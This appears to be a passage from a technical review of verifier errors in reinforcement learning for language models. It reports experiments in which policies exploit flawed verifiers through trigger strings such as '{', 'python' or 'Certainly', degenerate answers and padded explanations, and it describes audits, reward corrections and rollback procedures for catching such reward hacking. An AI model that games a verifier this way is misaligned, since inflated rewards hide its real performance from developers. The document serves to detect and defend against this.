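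The evidence that training tolerates verifier errors comes mainly from random errors. In one experiment, Lv and colleagues reversed all the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. This is consistent with the earlier measure J, recall minus the false positive rate, which was still positive in that run, at 0.2. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, J was zero and the model didn't learn.

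How much reward error training can tolerate depends on the model and the setup. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10% of rewards individually, rather than in whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The most direct way to test whether the two findings conflict is to put both kinds of error into the same task, which Egashira and colleagues did with arithmetic problems, according to Gupta and Joshi. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A verifier that wrongly accepted responses containing the trigger "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and one with the trigger "Certainly" held it at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. How much accuracy fell depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy wrote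 it at the start.

A systematic error is harmful mainly when the policy can produce the outputs that trigger it and gains from doing so. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which faulty unit tests accepted wrong programs and inflated the training reward. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

The two findings therefore mostly agree, but the first is little reassurance to a developer who uses a verifier model. When such a model accepts a colon or an opening phrase, the error is systematic because it depends on what the response contains. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model.

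### Errors that many questions share

A policy uses the same weights for every question, so a reward on one question changes its answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* measures this effect using 64 multiplication questions, 100 possible answers and a transformer of 101,706 parameters, a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every answer exactly.

The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. The experiment varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer, so the verifier's error rate stayed constant. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded responses were wrong. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 questions shared one accepted wrong answer, the share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy ended at 84.0%.

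These are averages over ten seeds. With the shared wrong answer, the final share ranged from 2% to 56% across seeds. Giving each question its own copy of the transformer removed the effect of sharing.

Suppose the shared wrong answer is 00. Training on a question where the verifier accepts 00 makes the policy more likely to write it on every question, and a rejection makes it less likely. Roughly, 00 becomes more common if the verifier accepts it on a share of questions larger than the policy's current acceptance rate, where the share gives more weight to questions on which the policy already writes 00 often. The acceptance rate rises as the policy improves, so an error can spread early in training and recede later.

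Another experiment in the same setting tested which errors to repair first. This time the verifier accepted two wrong answers to each question, one common to all questions and one specific to that question. One repair stopped the verifier from accepting the common answer, and the other stopped it from accepting any of the specific ones. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, so they would rank equally by error count.

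At the learning rate a developer would have chosen using the verifier's reward, true accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, a gap of 8 points. At three times that learning rate, the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reflect the difference.

The 38-point gap is the most striking result, but the smaller gap is the better estimate for a carefully tuned run. Shared weights explain little of even that smaller gap, since it was 6 points for a policy without them. The wrong answers were also planted in the model beforehand, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a real language model. Still, a reasoning opener that fools the verifier on most questions resembles the common wrong answer, while a parsing error that affects one fraction resembles a specific wrong answer,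 so it makes sense to fix the opener first.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact oracle

Arunkumar and colleagues compared a wider range of errors on their access-control task, where an exact program can score every explanation. They built seven verifiers, each with one deliberate flaw, and used each to train a policy.

The selection error, measured before training, is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. Each verifier was also checked for whether its scores were too high on average ("optimistic") or too low ("pessimistic"). Where a table cell has two scores, they come from two seeds. The starting policy had a true score of 0.731.

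| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | ignores irrelevant features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | no penalty for extra features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | misreads features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | same | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
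| Noise, 30% | same | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | lacks one rule of the program | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | extracts the reasons itself | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Policies exploited only the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, and did so by citing more and more features. Both verifiers were optimistic. The recall-only verifier gave the policy's explanations of new cases an average score of 0.974, but their true score was 0.692. The outcome-only verifier was also optimistic, but its reward was almost constant, so the policy could gain nothing by exploiting it.

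Random noise at 15% reduced the true score about as much as the sufficiency verifier did. This doesn't contradict the tolerance results, because the 15% applies to each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misread feature. The noisy verifier's own scores ended below the true ones, which would prompt a developer to investigate, while the sufficiency verifier reported near-perfect results.

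Per unit of selection error that reached the policy through training, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. A repetition with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, but the interval was 1.0 to 10.5, so only the direction is reasonably certain. The damage also depended on the policy's ability. A weak version of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost almost nothing with the sufficiency verifier, while a better-trained version lost 0.087.

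Selection error is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no answer verifier. If the verifier accepts correct responses at the rate R and wrong ones at the rate F, the selection error is

(1 − (R − F)) ÷ 2

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses (R = 0.9) and 2% of wrong ones (F = 0.02). If it has to pick the correct response from a pair containing one of each, and guesses when it accepts or rejects both, it will pick the wrong one 6% of the time. If the wrong response is a master key, an empty or generic response that the verifier accepts 90% of the time, the error rate rises to 50%, which is no better than chance. A developer should therefore calculate the error rate separately for each type of wrong response.

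### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the errors are random and the developer knows their rates, a formula can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two such corrections. The first, backward correction, replaces the reward r with

corrected reward = (r − F) ÷ (R − F)

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct responses (R = 0.8) and 10% of wrong ones (F = 0.1). An accepted response then receives a reward of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one receives about −0.14. On average, a correct response earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is about 1, and a wrong one earns 0. Each verdict is as unreliable as before, but the errors cancel over many responses. When R and F are close, dividing by R − F produces very large rewards and makes training unstable.

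The second method, forward correction, needs only R. It gives an accepted response the weight 1 − R and a rejected one the weight −R, here 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response then has an average weight of 0 and a wrong one −0.7, so training lowers the probability of wrong responses, which raises the probability of correct ones.

Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's usual normalisation, because it would turn rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

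R changes as the policy improves, so Cai and colleagues estimate it during the run. They send a random sample of the responses the rules rejected to TinyV, the small model for recovering wrongly rejected answers. Suppose the rules accept 400 responses and reject 600, and TinyV accepts 6 out of a sample of 60. This suggests that about 60 of the 600 were correct, so R is about 400 ÷ 460, or 87%. The calculation assumes that every response the rules accept is correct, which is nearly true for rules but not for a verifier model.

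The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that responses recovered by the small model also earned a reward.

| Policy | Before training | Rules | Language-model judge | Rules and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
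| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over rules alone. Rewarding the recovered answers without the correction led to lower scores than rules alone for three of the four policies, possibly because the small model also accepted wrong answers.

Neither formula can stop an exploit, because any correction that depends only on the verdict treats all accepted responses alike. For the verifier that accepts every "{", R is 1 and F is 0.05. Backward correction gives "{" a reward of 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, the same as a correct answer, and forward correction gives both a weight of 0. Gupta and Joshi also report that forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the policy's own mistakes.

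### Why a developer needs labels from outside the run

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record, which contains every question, response and verdict, is not enough in general to find an exploit. Two runs could have the same verifier, starting policy and random numbers but differ in whether all the accepted responses are correct. Correctness affects neither the verdicts nor the updates, so the two records would be identical. An alarm that uses only the record would therefore go off in both runs or in neither.

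The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing else about the task. Knowing that a colon is never an answer breaks the symmetry, so a simple program can catch degenerate responses. To catch a plausible wrong answer, somebody has to check correctness independently.

The proposed remedy is projected audit correction. During training, an auditor with reliable knowledge of the right answers labels some of the accepted responses. The algorithm uses the wrong ones to estimate h, the direction in which a change of the policy's weights would increase accepted errors fastest. It also estimates g, the direction that increases the reward fastest, and then adds this correction to the normal update:

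correction = −λ × (h − ((h · g) ÷ (g · g)) × g)

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction subtracts the part of h that lies along g, so for a small step it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If accepted errors become less likely and total acceptance is unaffected, correct responses must become more likely.

This guarantee has three conditions. The verifier must accept every correct response, the audits must cover all accepted errors or at least produce a correction in a similar direction, and the correction must stay stronger than the effect of the reward. Most rule-based verifiers fail the first condition. The second doesn't require auditing every response. If the auditor checks a random quarter of accepted responses and counts each error four times, the estimate is right on average but noisier.

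The test used Qwen2-0.5B and a digit-replacement task in which the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but wrong digits before them, so copying the hint earned a reward. Preliminary training used 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% responses that the verifier rejected.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
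| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted responses audited | – | 97.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter audited | – | 95.2% |

The effect, averaged over five seeds, is large, but the conditions were favourable. The exploit was common from the start, so every batch of audits contained examples, and the audit labels were always correct. In a run like those of Huang and colleagues, with 8,192 responses per step, if the verifier accepted half the responses, auditing a quarter of those would require about 1,000 labels per step. A stronger model would have to provide the labels, and any exploit that both it and the verifier accept would remain.

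A developer who uses trusted labels as rewards needs them often. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, replacing the flawed verifier with an exact one every tenth step meant that training that would have plateaued permanently was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the exact verifier every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Updating the verifier during the run

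In *Cooper*, Hong and colleagues update the verifier together with the policy, so that an exploit may stop working before the policy has learned it thoroughly. At each step, VerifyRM scores 16 responses to each question, and GRPO updates the policy. The verifier then trains on one pair of responses per question:

1. The positive is a response that math-verify accepts.
2. A language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer, which makes the negative.
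3. If math-verify still accepts the rewritten response, the model tries again.
4. The verifier's weights change so that the positive scores higher than the negative.

If no valid pair results, the verifier skips that question. The table adds the policies trained this way to the earlier comparison of average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | math-verify | VerifyRM, frozen | VerifyRM, updated |
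|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.9% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9% for the first policy with the frozen verifier, but their five benchmark scores average 29.2%, so the collapse was worse than they reported. With verifier updates, the training reward stayed near 0.5, and the verifier's accuracy on *VerifyBench*'s mathematics questions stayed close to 89.7%.

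Updating the verifier clearly helped, but the reason is less clear. The negatives are complete solutions with a changed answer, so the verifier never trains on the responses that the policy used to exploit it. Comparing similar solutions may make its score depend on the answer, or constantly changing the verifier may be enough to keep any one exploit from working for long. The policies also ended only half a point above those trained with math-verify, which was available throughout and takes much less compute.

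The method depends on the accuracy of its rules. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 responses that Math-verify accepted were correct, so the positives are fairly reliable. But it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, so its rejection is weaker evidence that a negative is wrong. A developer could add accepted degenerate responses as further negatives, though nobody seems to have tested this within *Cooper*.

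### An operating procedure

No published experiment tests a complete procedure for finding and correcting verifier errors during a training run. The procedure below combines steps that have worked individually with steps that are only inferred from the evidence.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Label a random sample of accepted responses | supported in a small language model; sample size is inference |
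| Look for one answer accepted against many references | inference from the multiplication experiment |
| Track reward, length and agreement with an oracle | supported; each revealed at least one failed run |
| Stop when a particular error keeps growing | inference |
| Retrain the verifier on the exploit | supported for one policy and judge |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | inference |

**Sampling.** Part of the sample has to be random, because nobody knows what a new exploit will look like. If an exploit makes up 1% of accepted responses, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it. For the same chance of catching an exploit that makes up 0.1%, the developer needs a sample of about 3,000. In a hybrid verifier, most labels should go to responses that only the verifier model accepted, since the rules are rarely wrong when they accept. If the developer labels 20% of those responses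 and 2% of the rest, each error found in the first group counts as 5 in the estimate of total errors, and each error found in the second counts as 50.

A program can also search all accepted responses for the same answer accepted against different references. If the verifier accepts "{" for a question whose reference is 0.3 and for another whose reference is 12, at least one verdict is wrong, and the developer can tell without labels. The program should count different references rather than questions, because "B" may be the right option for hundreds of questions. This search finds the widely shared errors that did the most damage in the multiplication experiment, but it would miss random gibberish, which is different every time.

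A sudden rise in reward to nearly 1 and a sharp drop in response length have each revealed a collapsed run, but neither is a reliable warning sign by itself. The developer should also track the share of accepted responses that the rules accept. If total acceptance rises while this share falls, the policy may be moving towards answers that only the verifier model accepts. It may also be learning to write correct answers in unusual forms, so the developer should label more responses rather than stop the run immediately. The strongest warning sign is a growing gap between the training reward and the oracle reward on the same responses.

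The frozen VerifyRM failed at around step 120. In Li and colleagues' runs with a binary judge, five of ten seeds collapsed on MATH, mostly to empty responses, which became fixed within about 170 steps. Checking every 20 steps whether to stop training would have allowed about six checks before the earliest of these failures.

Training can continue while the error rate is small and stable, because it tolerates many random errors, but a growing rate is a reason to stop. If 6 of 300 sampled responses were wrong at the start and 18 of 300 are wrong now, the increase is about two and a half standard errors, which justifies pausing to read the wrong responses. A pause is also justified when one wrong answer becomes more frequent over two checks in a row. These thresholds are a judgment that weighs the few hours lost to a false alarm against the 2,300 GPU hours that a missed collapse can waste.

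A rule that rejects the exact exploit string blocks it immediately, but the policy may find a variant, so the developer should also retrain the verifier. To do this, the developer adds the exploit to the training data as an adversarial negative for many different questions, together with matching positives. If there are several exploits, the developer should first fix the one with the largest product of extra reward and frequency, the two quantities that predicted the damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

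Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for this step. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning the judge on discovered tokens prevented all eight collapses from false positives across two datasets. New searches still found tokens that caused false positives, so the judge will probably need more than one repair. Before training resumes, the repaired verifier should rejudge the saved responses from the whole run. The developer can then check the verdicts that changed from YES to NO to make sure the verifier has not started rejecting correct answers.

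**Returning to an earlier checkpoint.** Repairing the verifier may not help a policy that has already collapsed. In Zhao and colleagues' run, thirteen strings without an answer made up 99.24% of the final outputs. With four responses per question, about 97% of groups would contain only these strings. The repaired verifier would reject all four responses in each of these groups, so the policy would learn nothing from those questions.

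Rolling back the policy is less necessary if it still writes many correct answers. The policy in the audit experiment, which had first been trained on data that was 30% correct, recovered without a rollback. But a policy that retains traces of an exploit can start using it again. Gupta and Joshi describe six models fine-tuned on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained hacking. Two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

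The developer should therefore run the saved checkpoints on the same sample of questions and count how often each writes the exploit. A sensible place to restart is the latest checkpoint that writes the exploit no more often than the original model. The optimiser's stored averages of past updates should come from that checkpoint too, because averages from a later one may briefly keep pushing the policy towards the exploit.
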